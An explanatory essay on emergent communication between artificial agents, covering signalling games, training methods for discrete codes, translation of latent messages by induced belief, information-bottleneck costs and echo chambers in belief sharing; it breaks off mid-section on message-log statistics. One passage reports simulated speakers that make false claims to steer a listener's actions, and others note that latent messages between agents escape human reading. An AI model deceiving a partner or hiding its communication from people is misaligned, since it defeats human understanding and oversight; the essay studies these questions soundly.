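# Discrete codes and language-like messages between artificial agents: what they convey and what they cause

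## The two kinds of message and the questions asked of them

Agents that share a task often see different parts of it, and they can do better by sending each other messages. An agent here is a program, usually a neural network, that takes in observations and chooses actions. Researchers have given such agents two main ways to communicate. In a learned code, the agents start with meaningless symbols and settle what each one is for while they train together. Language-like messages consist of human words, or of symbols that training has matched to the meanings of human words. The study of learned codes is called emergent communication or emergent language. The field grew quickly from 2016, as researchers took up reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding success. *Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 publications in the field.

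A person can read English but not a string of arbitrary symbols. Even so, agents that write in English do not necessarily show what they believe or why they act. An English sentence can misstate what its sender believes, and its receiver can act for reasons unrelated to it.

A target is in one of four rooms, each equally likely. A scout gets some evidence about which room it is. A hunter sees nothing and must choose a room, and both agents score 1 if the choice is right and 0 if it is wrong. In one round, the scout hears a noise through a wall and gives room 2 a probability of 0.7 and the other rooms 0.1 each. Those four numbers are the scout's belief, meaning the probabilities that an agent assigns to the possible states of the world or that its behaviour implies. Without a message, the hunter is right in one round in four. If a message sends it to room 2 in this round, it is right with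 probability 0.7.

### Lewis's signalling game

The philosopher David Lewis described the simplest form of this problem in *Convention* (1969). A sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal. A receiver observes the signal but not the state, and picks an act. Lewis's sender knows the state, so suppose for now that the scout has looked into all the rooms. *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* (Skyrms, 2008) describes a version with equal numbers of states, signals and acts, in which each state has exactly one correct act and the sender and receiver get the same payoff. The sender's strategy maps states to signals, and the receiver's strategy maps signals to acts.

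With four rooms and four symbols a, b, c and d, the pair does perfectly if the scout uses a different symbol for each room and the hunter reverses the mapping. Lewis called such an arrangement a signalling system. There are 24 of them, one for each way of assigning the symbols to the rooms, and all work equally well. The symbol c suits room 2 no better than any other room, so its meaning is a convention that depends on which system the two agents happen to have reached.

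They may reach something worse. In a pooling equilibrium, the scout sends the same symbol whatever it sees, and the hunter ignores it and goes to the most likely room. Neither can gain by changing alone, because the hunter would ignore a more informative symbol and the current one carries no information about the room. Pooling can also be partial. For example, the scout may use symbol a for room 1, b for room 2 and c for both rooms 3 and 4, while the hunter goes to room 4 on receiving c and would do the same on receiving d, which the scout never sends. The pair then wins three rounds in four and is stuck, because the scout would gain by using d for room 3 only if the hunter already took d to mean room 3, and the hunter can't learn this without ever receiving d.

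Skyrms reports that learning does not always end in a signalling system, even though signalling systems are the only arrangements in which any agent who deviates alone does worse. He uses replicator dynamics, equations in which strategies that score above average spread, and which also describe a limiting case of reinforcement learning. With two equally likely states, almost every starting point leads to a signalling system. If one state is much more likely than the other, or if there is a third state, an appreciable share of starting points can end in full or partial pooling. So agents with identical interests and enough symbols may still finish training with a code that fails to separate states they need to tell apart.

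Skyrms also lets senders see only part of the state. One scout learns whether the target is in rooms 1–2 or rooms 3–4, another learns whether the room number is odd or even, and each sends one of two signals. The hunter can identify the room only by combining both signals.

Experiments on neural networks use a version of the game called the referential game, in which a sender describes a target and a receiver must pick it out from alternatives. In *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016) showed both agents two photographs, drawn from 463 kinds of object, and told only the sender which was the target. The sender chose one symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100, the receiver used it to pick a picture, and both scored 1 if the choice was correct. Success reached 99 or 100 per cent. One type of sender, a plain network with no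 built-in tendency to compare the two pictures feature by feature, used only two symbols to achieve this, even when it had 100 available. Two symbols are enough because the receiver can see both pictures and needs only the answer to one yes-or-no question to choose between them.

The researchers thought the two symbols stood, roughly, for living and non-living things. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) describes a later experiment that makes this reading doubtful. In 2018, Bouchacourt and Baroni trained agents on the same game and then tested them on blobs of random noise, and the agents did nearly as well as on photographs. The agents probably used the symbols to compare shallow visual properties such as brightness. A high score in a referential game proves that the messages conveyed something useful, but doesn't show what they conveyed.

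### One report in three forms

In a learned code, the scout that has only heard a noise might send the two symbols "c a", where training has associated c with room 2 and a with weak evidence. A pair of agents trained from a different random start would probably use different symbols, and an outsider could learn what "c a" means only by watching when the scout sends it and what the hunter does next. In English, the scout might send "Probably room 2, but I only heard a noise", using words whose meanings English speakers settled long before the agents existed.

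The scout can also skip symbols and send the hunter a latent message, which is a list of numbers from the scout's own internal layers, such as (0.31, −1.20, 0.07, …). *On the Role of Emergent Communication for Social Learning* (2023) notes that continuous messages can carry the most information but that people cannot read them. Lazaridou and Baroni argue that a vector connecting two networks works like another layer in a single larger network and gives each agent access to the other's internal states, so the agents are separate only if the channel is discrete.

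Vocabulary size and message length limit what a discrete message can convey. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont, 2026) defines the vocabulary as a finite set of symbols and a message as a finite sequence of those symbols. In a learned code, the designer fixes only the vocabulary and usually a maximum length, and the rules for combining and interpreting symbols come from training. With V symbols and messages of length L, there are V^L possible messages. Two symbols and a length of 2 give four messages, one for each room. Adding "fairly sure" or "just guessing" to each room requires eight messages, so the length must increase to 3. A finite set of messages can't represent every possible belief exactly, so discrete messages of bounded length can only approximate some beliefs.

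The limits can be very loose in practice. *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games* (Havrylov and Titov, 2017) allowed 10,000 symbols and lengths up to 14, which makes 10^56 messages of the full length. It used a harder referential game, in which the sender saw only the target and the receiver had to find it among 127 other images. The agents' messages went from the general to the particular. In "5261 2250 5211", the first symbol was associated with food, the second with baked food and the third with pizza.

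Peters and colleagues list only ten works that gave the agents a natural-language vocabulary and 22 that used only continuous messages. Nearly all the others they list used abstract tokens or strings of bits. They also object that a ready-made vocabulary leaves the agents much less to invent for themselves.

A network needs its symbols as numbers, usually in the form of one-hot vectors, which have one entry per symbol, all 0 except a single 1. With four symbols, a is (1, 0, 0, 0) and c is (0, 0, 1, 0). Any two one-hot vectors are equally far apart, which is convenient but means the format cannot show that "room 2, fairly sure" is closer to "room 2, certain" than to "room 4, certain". *Emergent Discrete Communication in Semantic Spaces* (2021) argues that one-hot symbols are inadequate in many settings for this kind of reason, and reports that agents coped better with noise when they also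 learned where to place each symbol in a continuous space.

### Why discrete symbols are hard to train

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. Training calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, working backwards from the hunter's choice through every step that led to it, and then adjusts the weights to lower the error. This calculation can pass through a latent message, because changing a number in it from 0.31 to 0.32 shifts the hunter's output slightly, but it can't pass through a symbol. Suppose the scout's network gives a, b, c and d the probabilities 0.2, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, and the scout sends the most likely one. If the 0.5 rises to 0.51, the scout still sends c, the hunter does what it did before, and the measured effect is zero. At the point where one symbol overtakes another, the message jumps and no gradient exists. Drawing the symbol at random from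 those probabilities doesn't help, because a random draw has no well-defined gradient either.

REINFORCE, the oldest remedy in common use, trains the scout from the reward instead of sending a gradient through the message. The scout samples a symbol, the agents play the round, and training makes that symbol more likely in that situation in proportion to the reward. Averaged over many rounds, these updates move the scout toward symbols that earn more reward. Each update is noisy, though, because the scout learns how well the round went but not how another symbol would have done.

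Gumbel-Softmax, which Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, introduced, replaces the draw with a smooth imitation of it. If the scout gives symbol i the probability π_i, training adds a random number g_i to its logarithm and computes

y_i = exp((log π_i + g_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp((log π_j + g_j)/τ).

The result is a blend such as (0.05, 0.04, 0.88, 0.03), through which gradients can pass. The temperature τ sets how sharp the blend is. Near 0, the blend approaches a one-hot vector, but the gradients become erratic. Blends also carry more information than symbols do, and Havrylov and Titov saw success fall by up to 20 per cent when agents that had trained on blends had to use real symbols. They therefore used the "straight-through" version, which sends the real symbol forward and uses the blend only to compute the gradient. This gradient is biased, but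 REINFORCE usually needed five times as many updates and did better only when messages were one symbol long.

Vector quantisation replaces the network's output with the nearest entry in a codebook, a list of learned vectors, instead of using one-hot vectors. In the backward pass, the system copies the gradient past this lookup unchanged, while extra terms in the objective pull the entries and the outputs towards each other. van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, devised the method to compress images and sound. Samiei and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *VQEL*, applied it to the referential game by having an agent first play against itself, but returned to REINFORCE when the agent had to send symbols to a separate agent.

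The choice of method affects both speed and the feedback the scout learns from. Under Gumbel-Softmax, gradients from the hunter's errors adjust the scout's weights during training, so the two learn almost as one network, even though they later exchange only symbols. Under REINFORCE, the scout learns only from the score.

### Two senses of grounding

None of these methods gives a symbol a meaning that a person would recognise. Researchers call what is missing "grounding", and they use the term for two different things.

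Grounding in observation is training that ties a message to what the sender perceives. Peters and colleagues similarly call a language grounded when it is tightly bound to concepts and objects in the environment. If the scout sends c whenever it hears a noise from room 2, and only then, c is grounded in observation, even though c isn't part of any human language.

Grounding in language is training that ties a message to the meaning of human words or sentences, and the tie can be weak or strong. Havrylov and Titov describe a weak form, which penalises the sender for messages that are improbable according to a language model (a system that estimates how likely a string of words is in ordinary text). The penalty makes messages resemble English, but the words need not have their English meanings. "Red" may refer to something else, and a scout trained this way could send "room three is empty"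 whenever the target is in room 2. They suggest strengthening the tie by also training the sender to caption images, so that its words have to fit the picture.

A message can have either sort of grounding without the other. For example, a scout that writes "The target is in room 2" in every round, whatever it has heard, uses words with their ordinary meanings but reports nothing it has perceived.

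### Encoding, belief and cause

Three questions about the scout's message need separate evidence. Does the message encode the scout's belief? Does the hunter come to hold that belief? Does the content of the message cause the hunter's choice of room?

Evidence on encoding usually begins with positive signalling, meaning that the message depends on what the sender has seen or intends to do. This is a weaker condition than encoding a belief. For example, a scout that sends c for any noise from room 2, loud or faint, signals positively but does not convey how sure it is.

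Even when a message encodes the belief in full, the hunter may ignore the channel or read c as room 3. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* (Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao, 2017) identifies a signal's informational content with the probabilities of the states given that signal. If the scout sends c only when the target is in room 2, the content of c is (0, 1, 0, 0), even if the hunter answers every symbol with the worst possible act. Because this content depends only on the sender and the world, the paper defines a separate "functional content", which a signal has only where the success of the receiver's responses helps to keep the arrangement stable.

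In the next case, the hunter takes up the belief but does not act on it. The target was usually in room 2 during training, and the hunter formed a fixed habit of going there. When the scout's report arrives, the hunter's internal estimate for room 2 rises to 0.7 and it goes to room 2, as it would have done anyway. In a log of the round, the scout's belief, its message, the hunter's belief and the hunter's act all match. The habit can be detected only by changing the message. If the symbol for room 3 is substituted, the hunter's estimate changes but it still walks to room 2.

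In Lewis's game, the receiver's rule maps each signal directly to an act, with no belief in between. If an experimenter infers the hunter's belief from the room it picks, the question about its belief becomes the same as the question about its act. Separating them requires another measure of the belief, such as one based on the hunter's internal activations or on how it would divide a stake among the four rooms.

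Positive listening means that the receiver's belief or behaviour changes because of the message. Lazaridou and Baroni, following work by Lowe and others, warn that a drop in score when the channel is removed is weak evidence of this, because the extra network parts that make up the channel may have helped the agents to learn without ever carrying a message. Better tests keep the channel and alter the messages, and causal influence of communication measures how much the receiver's choice then changes.

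Even a positive result there may not show that the content had an effect. A hunter might set off for room 2 whenever the message is long, because the scout wrote longer sentences about room 2 in training. The sentence then causes the act through its length rather than its meaning. The content can also cause the act without conveying the scout's belief. For example, the scout might believe the target is in room 2 but write "room 3", and the hunter goes to room 3 because that is what the sentence means. A message is faithful only if its stated or decoded content both matches the sender's belief and causes the receiver's action.

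This problem is worse for English than for a learned code. A learned code has no meaning apart from its use, so if long strings of c send the hunter to room 2 and short ones do not, we can fairly say that length is part of what the code means. But an English sentence keeps its ordinary meaning however the agents use it, so the hunter may be responding to some feature other than the meaning a person reads, with nothing in the text to show it.

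## Formal accounts of a message as a belief

Planning researchers had a account of what messages do before neural networks were used to develop codes. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) separates acts that change the world from messages, which change only what the receivers believe. In this model, beliefs have no value of their own, so a message helps only if it leads to a better act. Messages can still make planning much easier. Finding the best joint plan for a team that cannot communicate is NEXP-complete, which means that even checking a proposed solution can take exponentially long. If messages are free, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete, so it can be solved with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

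The agents store a belief as the full list of everything they have observed and received. This list is enough for planning, but it gives no way to tell how close two messages are in meaning, or whether a symbol and an English sentence express the same belief.

### Meaning as an induced belief

Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) supplied a measure in *Translating Neuralese*. They wanted to interpret the latent messages that cooperating networks send each other, which are lists of 64 numbers in a private language they called neuralese. Machine translation normally learns from sentences that people have already translated, but nobody speaks both neuralese and English. Pairing the messages that a network and a person send in the same situation doesn't solve this, because the two may choose to report different things. For example, one driver near a junction may give coordinates while another says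 only that the car is entering it.

So they compare messages by the beliefs that the messages ought to produce. Let x_a be what the sender observes, x_b what the receiver observes, and z the message. The meaning of z for a receiver who observes x_b is a probability distribution over what the sender may have observed:

β(z, x_b) = p(x_a | z, x_b) = p(z | x_a) p(x_a, x_b) / Σ_x′ p(z | x′) p(x′, x_b).

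The term p(z | x_a) is the probability that the sender sends z after observing x_a, and p(x_a, x_b) is the probability that the two observations occur together. The sum runs over everything the sender might have observed and makes the probabilities add up to 1. A receiver who knows p(z | x_a) would get this formula by applying Bayes' rule.

Suppose the scout has seen the target but uses its code inconsistently, sending c in 70 per cent of rounds when the target is in room 2 and in 10 per cent when it is in any other room. The rooms are equally likely, so β(c) puts 0.7 on room 2 and 0.1 on each of the others. If the hunter has already ruled out room 1, the meaning of c becomes a belief with 0.78 on room 2 and 0.11 on each of rooms 3 and 4. The definition also applies to an English phrase, with p(z | x_a) as how often people say the phrase after observing x_a. Meaning in this sense depends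 on how a message is used, and is close to the informational content that Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao assign to a signal, with the receiver's own observation added.

To compare two beliefs, the method uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D_KL(β ‖ β′) = Σ_x β(x) log(β(x)/β′(x)),

which is zero when the beliefs are identical and grows as they move apart. The score of a translation is the average of this quantity:

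q(z, z′) = E[D_KL(β(z, X_b) ‖ β(z′, X_b)) | z, z′].

Here z is the message to translate, z′ is the candidate translation, X_b is the receiver's observation, which varies from round to round, and E is the average over situations in which the two messages would be used. The best translation is the phrase with the lowest q. The score penalises overclaiming much more than vagueness, so it depends on the direction of translation. If people say "it's in room 2" only after seeing the target there, translating the sloppy c as that phrase gives an infinite q, because the phrase rules out rooms that c leaves open. Translating the phrase as c gives a q of only log(1/0.7), or about 0.36.

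A realistic game has too many possible observations to sum over, so Andreas and colleagues estimated q from samples. They trained one network to imitate the artificial sender and another to predict, from transcripts, which phrases people use in which situations.

A conventional criterion picks the phrase that people use most often in the situations where the neuralese message occurs. It can select a phrase such as "not sure" because it is common, even though it tells the listener almost nothing. The belief criterion ignores how common a phrase is. If some drivers give absolute positions and others give relative ones, and the network's code exactly matches one of these strategies, the phrases with the lowest q come from that strategy even if few people use it.

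### When the right action needs a false belief

Andreas and colleagues call a definition of meaning pragmatic if it identifies a message with the behaviour it produces, p(u_b | z, x_b), where u_b is the receiver's action. Their own definition, which uses beliefs, is semantic. The two definitions give different results in a small example with three shapes.

In a game with two players and three shapes, the first player knows which shape is the target, and the second must pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match its size. One shape has few sides and is large. The other two have many sides, but one is small and the other, a hexagon, is large. Players whose language has a name for every shape always win. Players who have only the words "few" and "many" win at most two times in three, because "many" covers both a large shape and a small one.

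Suppose "hexagon" has to be translated into the poorer language. "Many" gives the listener a correct but incomplete belief, split equally between the hexagon and the small shape, so it has to guess which lever to pull. "Few" makes the listener certain of the wrong shape, but it pulls the right lever. A translator designed only to get the right lever pulled would therefore choose "few". Andreas and colleagues chose the semantic definition because they wanted people to understand the networks, and a false belief defeats that purpose even when it leads to the right action.

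Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2021), in *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions*, simulated three speakers to study how far the aim of influencing a listener's beliefs can diverge from the aim of influencing its actions. The first speaker maximised the probability that the listener assigns to the true state of the world, the second the probability that the listener takes the best available action, and the third the listener's expected reward. In a Lewis game, where only one action earns a reward, all three behaved identically and always told the truth. So one cannot tell from a standard referential game whether a sender aims to influence its partner's beliefs or actions.

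They then gave the listener a choice among three objects whose colours and shapes each added to or subtracted from their value. The speaker could make one claim about the value of one feature. A false claim that circles are worth 2, for instance, can lead the listener to the best object if that object happens to be a circle. Across all 84 possible sets of three objects, the speaker that aimed to improve the listener's beliefs always told the truth, and its listener picked the best object half the time, for an average reward of 0.54. The speaker that aimed to improve the listener's actions told the truth 33 per cent of the time, and its listener picked the best object 77 per cent of the time, for an average reward of 1.18. If that listener used the same claim to choose from other sets, its reward fell to 0.49, below what the truthful speaker's listener earned.

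The third speaker was little more honest in this game, at 36 per cent, but it became more truthful when Sumers and colleagues had it consider a wider range of choices the listener might face. These are calculations about idealised speakers whose words already have fixed meanings, so they don't show that trained agents will lie. They do suggest that being truthful is useful when a receiver will reuse the belief, and that a narrow task gives a sender little reason to be truthful.

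### Why a good translation costs little reward

Andreas and colleagues proved a limit on how much reward is lost when messages are translated by belief. In their simplified game, a sender sends one message, a listener takes one action, and the reward lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the two observations and the action. A rational listener takes the action with the highest expected reward under the belief β. If q(z, z′), measured with natural logarithms, is at most D, a rational listener who receives the translation z′ gets on average at most √(2D) less reward than one who understands z.

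The proof shows that a small divergence between beliefs implies a small difference in probabilities, which in turn implies a small difference in reward. Let δ be the total variation distance between β and β′, which is the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to any one event. By Pinsker's inequality, D_KL(β ‖ β′) ≥ 2δ². Averaging over the receiver's observations gives D ≥ 2E[δ²]. By Jensen's inequality, E[δ²] ≥ (E[δ])², so D ≥ 2(E[δ])² and therefore E[δ] ≤ √(D/2).

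The expected value of any quantity between 0 and 1, such as reward, changes by at most δ when β′ replaces β. Let u be the action the listener would take on the original message and u′ the action it takes on the translation. The expected reward of u is at most δ lower under β′ than under β. Under β′, the expected reward of u′ is at least as high as that of u, since the listener chose u′. Switching back to β lowers the expected reward of u′ by at most another δ. The true expected reward of u′ is therefore at most 2δ below that of u, and the average loss is at most 2√(D/2) = √(2D).

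With D = 0.02 the bound is 0.2, so a listener that would have earned 0.85 still earns at least 0.65. With D = 0.5 the bound is 1, which is uninformative because no listener can lose more than 1. The bound is also uninformative in the shapes example. Translating "hexagon" as "many" gives q = log 2, or about 0.69, and a listener that then picks a lever at random loses half the reward. Translating it as "few" gives an infinite q, but the listener loses nothing.

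Beliefs that are close guarantee rewards that are close, then, but high reward is no evidence that the listener's belief is right.

The theorem is also about an ideal receiver. The formula for β includes the sender's habits and how often different situations occur, but not how the actual receiver behaves. If the hunter walks to room 2 out of habit, β(c) stays the same. Andreas and colleagues acknowledge that neither people nor their networks generally compute such a distribution explicitly, though earlier work had success modelling both as Bayesian reasoners. It is safest to read β as the belief that a message would justify.

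### Tests on colours, birds and driving

Andreas and colleagues tried the method on three games. Two were referential games in which both players saw either a pair of colours or a pair of bird photographs. In the third, two cars that could not see each other had to reach their goals without colliding. The candidate English messages were single colour names for the colour game, the 50 most frequent two-word phrases in a set of bird descriptions for the bird game, and, for the driving game, messages of one to three words from 382 games that pairs of paid online workers had played.

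*Translating Neuralese* tested belief by showing a listener a translated message and two situations and asking which one the sender had been in. Random guessing scores 0.50. For English, a simple regression was used in place of human listeners. It scored how well a message's words fitted a situation, ignoring their order, and agreed with people's judgements 83 per cent of the time on colours and 77 per cent on both birds and driving. The table gives the paper's scores. Where a translator stood between the two players, the score on the conventional criterion comes first and the score on the belief criterion second.

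| Game | Network to network | Person to model listener | Network to model listener, translated | Person to network, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.72 / 0.86 | 0.70 / 0.73 |
| Birds | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.57 / 0.75 | 0.55 / 0.60 |
| Driving | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.45 / 0.57 | 0.45 / 0.61 |

The belief criterion did better in all six comparisons. On colours, the model listener did slightly better with translated neuralese than with what people had written, and Andreas and colleagues infer that the network had learned a more effective way to tell colours apart. Driving was much harder, and the score of 0.57 there is not far above chance.

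I would put more weight on the ranking than on the scores themselves.

The translator's model of English speakers and the model listener both learned from the same human data, so they may share mistakes that a real listener would expose. The method also returns a phrase for every message, however poor the best match is. The bird translations included "large bird", "black wings" and "small brown", which suggested that the network was using size and colour. But the method might well have assigned similar phrases to a network that compared only the overall brightness of the pictures, because its list of phrases contained nothing closer.

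A separate test measured reward in the driving game. Two networks sharing neuralese earned 1.93 on average and completed the task 71 per cent of the time. In other trials, a network played through the translator with a recording of a person's moves and messages. The recording stayed the same whatever the network sent, so these trials tested translation only from English into neuralese. The belief criterion gave a reward of 1.54 and the conventional one 1.49, both with 67 per cent completed. Random translations still gave 1.35 and 64 per cent, so most of the success in this test did not depend on the content of the messages.

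A follow-up, *Analogs of Linguistic Structure in Deep Representations* (2017), used the same approach to look for compositional structure in the vectors. The problem remains for agents built on language models. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of latent messages between such agents, estimates that these messages are three to four orders of magnitude more information-dense than natural language, and notes that people need extra tools to interpret them.

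### The price of a finer belief

A translation can't restore a distinction that the sender's code never made, and finer codes cost more bits. The information bottleneck is a way of pricing this trade-off. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, apply it to a speaker whose intended meaning M is itself a probability distribution over the states Y of the environment, like the scout's four numbers. The speaker compresses M into a word W. An ideal listener then forms the belief M̂, which is the average of all the meanings that lead to that word, weighted by how often they do. An efficient code minimises

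I(M;W) − λ I(W;Y).

The mutual information I(M;W) is the number of bits that the words carry about the speaker's meanings, and measures the complexity of the code. I(W;Y) is the number of bits that the words carry about the environment. The weight λ sets how much the second is worth relative to the first. The loss of belief enters through an identity:

I(W;Y) = I(M;Y) − E[D_KL(M ‖ M̂)].

What a code fails to convey about the environment is thus exactly the average KL divergence between the speaker's belief and the listener's.

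Suppose the scout is certain of the room in half of all rounds. In the other half, it gives one room a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each. Each of the four rooms is equally often the likeliest, so the scout has eight possible beliefs. A code with four symbols can identify the likeliest room but not how sure the scout is. When the hunter receives the symbol for room 2, it can do no better than average the two cases, giving 0.85 to room 2 and 0.05 to each of the others. The hunter's belief is off by log₂(1/0.85), or 0.23 bits, when the scout was certain, and by 0.10 bits when the scout was 70 per cent sure. The average loss is about 0.17 bits, which one more bit in the message, for "certain" or "fairly sure", removes.

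| Code | Bits sent, I(M;W) | Bits conveyed about the room, I(W;Y) | Rounds in which the hunter is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| Four symbols | 2 | 1.15 | 85% |
| Eight symbols | 3 | 1.32 | 85% |

Between the last two codes, the eight-symbol one is better only if λ exceeds about 5.9, since it uses a whole extra bit to convey 0.17 bits more information. If the hunter only decides which room to enter, reward gives the agents no reason to learn the extra bit, because the hunter goes to the most likely room under either code. The bit would be useful if the hunter could also stay put for a guaranteed reward of 0.8. The hunter would then stay put whenever the scout was only fairly sure, and the average reward would rise from 0.85 to 0.90.

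These quantities stay the same if the phrase "room 2, fairly sure" replaces a symbol, or if a symbol replaces the phrase. A learned code with eight symbols conveys the scout's full belief. A scout that writes English but uses only four sentences of the form "It's in room 2" loses the same 0.17 bits as the four-symbol code. English has many ways to express doubt, but they help only if the sender uses them consistently.

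There is good evidence that human vocabularies are close to the optimum for this trade-off. Zaslavsky and colleagues analysed names for 330 colours in American English and 110 languages of non-industrialised societies. All the languages came near the theoretical limit, deviating from the optimum by an average of 0.18, compared with 0.70 under an earlier account of efficiency. According to *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026), researchers have since applied the method to grammatical person, words such as "this" and "that", and tense.

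### What task reward leaves out

Agents trained for reward tend to send little more information than the receiver needs, as the scout example predicts. *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages* (Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues, 2019) describes a game in which a sender sees an eight-bit number and a receiver, given some of the bits, must output the whole number. The sender had 1,024 symbols, enough to transmit the full number every round, but in successful runs its messages carried close to the minimum information the receiver needed. When the receiver already had all eight bits, however, the messages still carried considerable information about the number. Shuffling them didn't change the score, which shows that the receiver was ignoring them, so training put no pressure on the sender to simplify them.

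Designers can reward accurate belief directly, by training the listener to reconstruct the speaker's internal representation. In *Bridging semantics and pragmatics in information-theoretic emergent communication*, Gualdoni, Tucker and colleagues trained agents on photographs with three weighted aims: picking the right object, reconstructing the speaker's representation, and keeping the code simple. They used VQ-VIB, which combines vector quantisation with the information bottleneck. Agents trained only to pick the right object did so 95 per cent of the time, but their reconstruction error was 20, against 0.13 for agents trained only to reconstruct. Part of that gap may be due to scale, because the task reward did not depend on the listener's numbers being in the same units as the speaker's. The codes that best matched English naming came from agents trained with 98 per cent of the weight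 on reconstruction, and these agents picked the right object only 72 per cent of the time.

Another option is to change the measure of success. In *Emergent Communication* (Rita, Pietquin and colleagues, 2022), the listener outputs a probability for every possible object, and both agents' score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true object.

 With this reward the scout's extra bit pays in full: a hunter that had to give odds on the rooms would gain 0.17 bits per round from it. The loss also splits into two parts:

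loss = H(X|M) + E[D_KL(ρ*(·|m) ‖ ρ(·|m))].

X is the object and M the message. The first term, the conditional entropy H(X|M), is the uncertainty about the object that remains after the message, even for a perfect listener. The second term compares ρ*, the belief that Bayes' rule gives based on how the speaker uses its messages, with ρ, the belief that the actual listener outputs. β does not make this comparison. Rita and colleagues estimate the two terms by freezing both agents and training a fresh listener on the speaker's messages until it stops improving. The fresh listener's loss approximates the first term, and the original listener's additional loss approximates the second. They found that ordinary training overfits the second term, so the listener interprets messages correctly for familiar objects but not for new ones. Controlling this overfitting made the codes more structured and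 improved generalisation.

The task also determines whether a message corresponds to anything a person would recognise. In *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*, Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024) call a code semantically consistent if two inputs that share a message are, on average, more alike than two random inputs. They prove that a code can be optimal for a referential game without having this property. If 1,000 pictures are randomly divided among 100 messages, ten to each, a target and a random alternative share a message only about one time in a hundred. The receiver therefore nearly always identifies the target, and grouping the pictures by content would do no better. If the receiver must instead reconstruct the picture, its best answer is the average of all the pictures that share the message. The error is then the variation within each group, so every optimal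 code groups similar pictures together.

A message from the lottery code still has a definite β, spread over ten unrelated pictures. But no ordinary English phrase induces that belief, so even the best translation would have a high q. Trained networks don't necessarily learn such a code, but the result helps explain how the agents could play the referential game with blobs of noise.

### Agents that pass beliefs back and forth

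When agents keep reporting to each other, a message can do harm even if it matches its sender's belief exactly. This problem has come up in active inference, a theory in which agents hold a probabilistic model of their world and act to minimise free energy, roughly a measure of how badly the model accounts for what they observe. In *Federated inference and belief sharing*, Friston, Parr and colleagues (2024) simulated three agents that each saw the world from a different position and broadcast their posteriors, their beliefs after taking the evidence into account. The researchers compare the agents to birds watching for predators, whose shared belief can be more precise than any one bird's.

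Çatal, Van de Maele and colleagues (2024), in *Belief sharing*, found a flaw in the simplest version of this scheme, in which each agent treats another's posterior as a fresh observation. An agent's new belief is proportional to the product of its prior (what it believed beforehand), its own evidence and the message it receives. But the message is the product of the other agent's prior and evidence, so if both agents started with the same prior, each counts it twice.

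Exchanging and multiplying posteriors can make two scouts almost certain within three rounds, without any evidence. Both start with a probability of 0.4 for room 2 and 0.2 for each of the other three rooms, and neither observes anything. Each scout's probability for room 2 rises to 0.57 after the first exchange, 0.84 after the second and 0.99 after the third, even though every report accurately states the sender's belief.

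In the simulations of Çatal and colleagues, agents moved around a network of locations in search of an object. Two agents that began with a slight belief in locations 11 and 13, and could not move to check, grew steadily more confident in them. The researchers call this an echo chamber. In another run, four agents began with a strong belief in location 1. All of them eventually went there and failed to see the object, yet they could not drop the belief. This is unsurprising, because with the sensors in the simulation, one failure to see the object should divide the odds on that location by 4, whereas three messages that each favour it by 9 to 1 multiply them by 729. *Coherent belief and opinion propagation produces more echo chambers* (2026) used a different kind of model, a simulated social network, and there too echo chambers became more common when agents could pass on beliefs as well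 as opinions.

As a remedy, Çatal and colleagues propose sending only the evidence. Each agent reports where it is and whether it sees the object, and the others update as if they had looked there themselves. When the researchers repeated the two runs this way, both failures disappeared. Across all combinations of starting positions and object locations, however, agents that shared evidence found the object about as often as those that shared posteriors, so the find rate alone would not have revealed the fault in sharing posteriors. Both groups did better than agents that did not communicate.

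The fault lies in how the receiver reads the message. The formula for β depends on how likely the sender was to send this message after each possible observation. If a scout would have reported "0.4 on room 2" whatever it saw, the report gives the hunter no information, and β leaves the hunter's belief unchanged. To apply the formula, though, the hunter has to know how much of a report is new evidence. "Probably room 2, but I only heard a noise" helps because it gives the evidence along with the conclusion, so a hunter that heard the same noise can avoid counting it twice. A learned code could do the same with a separate symbol for the source of the evidence, provided the task rewards the agents for developing one.

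## Statistics on message logs: what learned codes encode

A log of a trained pair of agents records what the sender saw and which message it sent in each round. Researchers can compute statistics from this log without examining the networks' internals or interfering with the channel, so these statistics are the natural first step in studying a learned code.

### The measures

A log gives the mutual information between messages and situations directly:

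I(M;S) = Σ_{m,s} p(m,s) log₂ [p(m,s) / (p(m) p(s))].

Here p(m,s) is the share of rounds in which message m and situation s occur together, and p(m) and p(s) are their separate shares. The result is zero if messages and situations vary independently. If there are four equally likely rooms, and a scout sends a for room 1, b for room 2 and c for rooms 3 and 4, the result is 1.5 bits, out of the 2 bits needed to identify the room. Short logs inflate the result. If every message in the log is different, each one occurs with only one situation, and the formula gives its maximum even if the sender picked its symbols at random.

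Speaker consistency uses the same formula but replaces the situation with the sender's own action a:

SC = Σ_{a,m} p(a,m) log₂ [p(a,m) / (p(a) p(m))].

Lazaridou and Baroni attribute speaker consistency to Jaques and others and class it as a test of positive signalling. Suppose the scout also walks to a room, and sends b when, and only when, it is about to walk to room 2. Its speaker consistency is then high, whether it uses b to announce a plan or the noise behind the wall triggers both the symbol and the walk.

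Neither formula depends on how a code is built. Context independence, which comes from Bogin and others, rewards a code for having one symbol per concept:

CI = (1/|C|) Σ_c p(s_c | c) · p(c | s_c).

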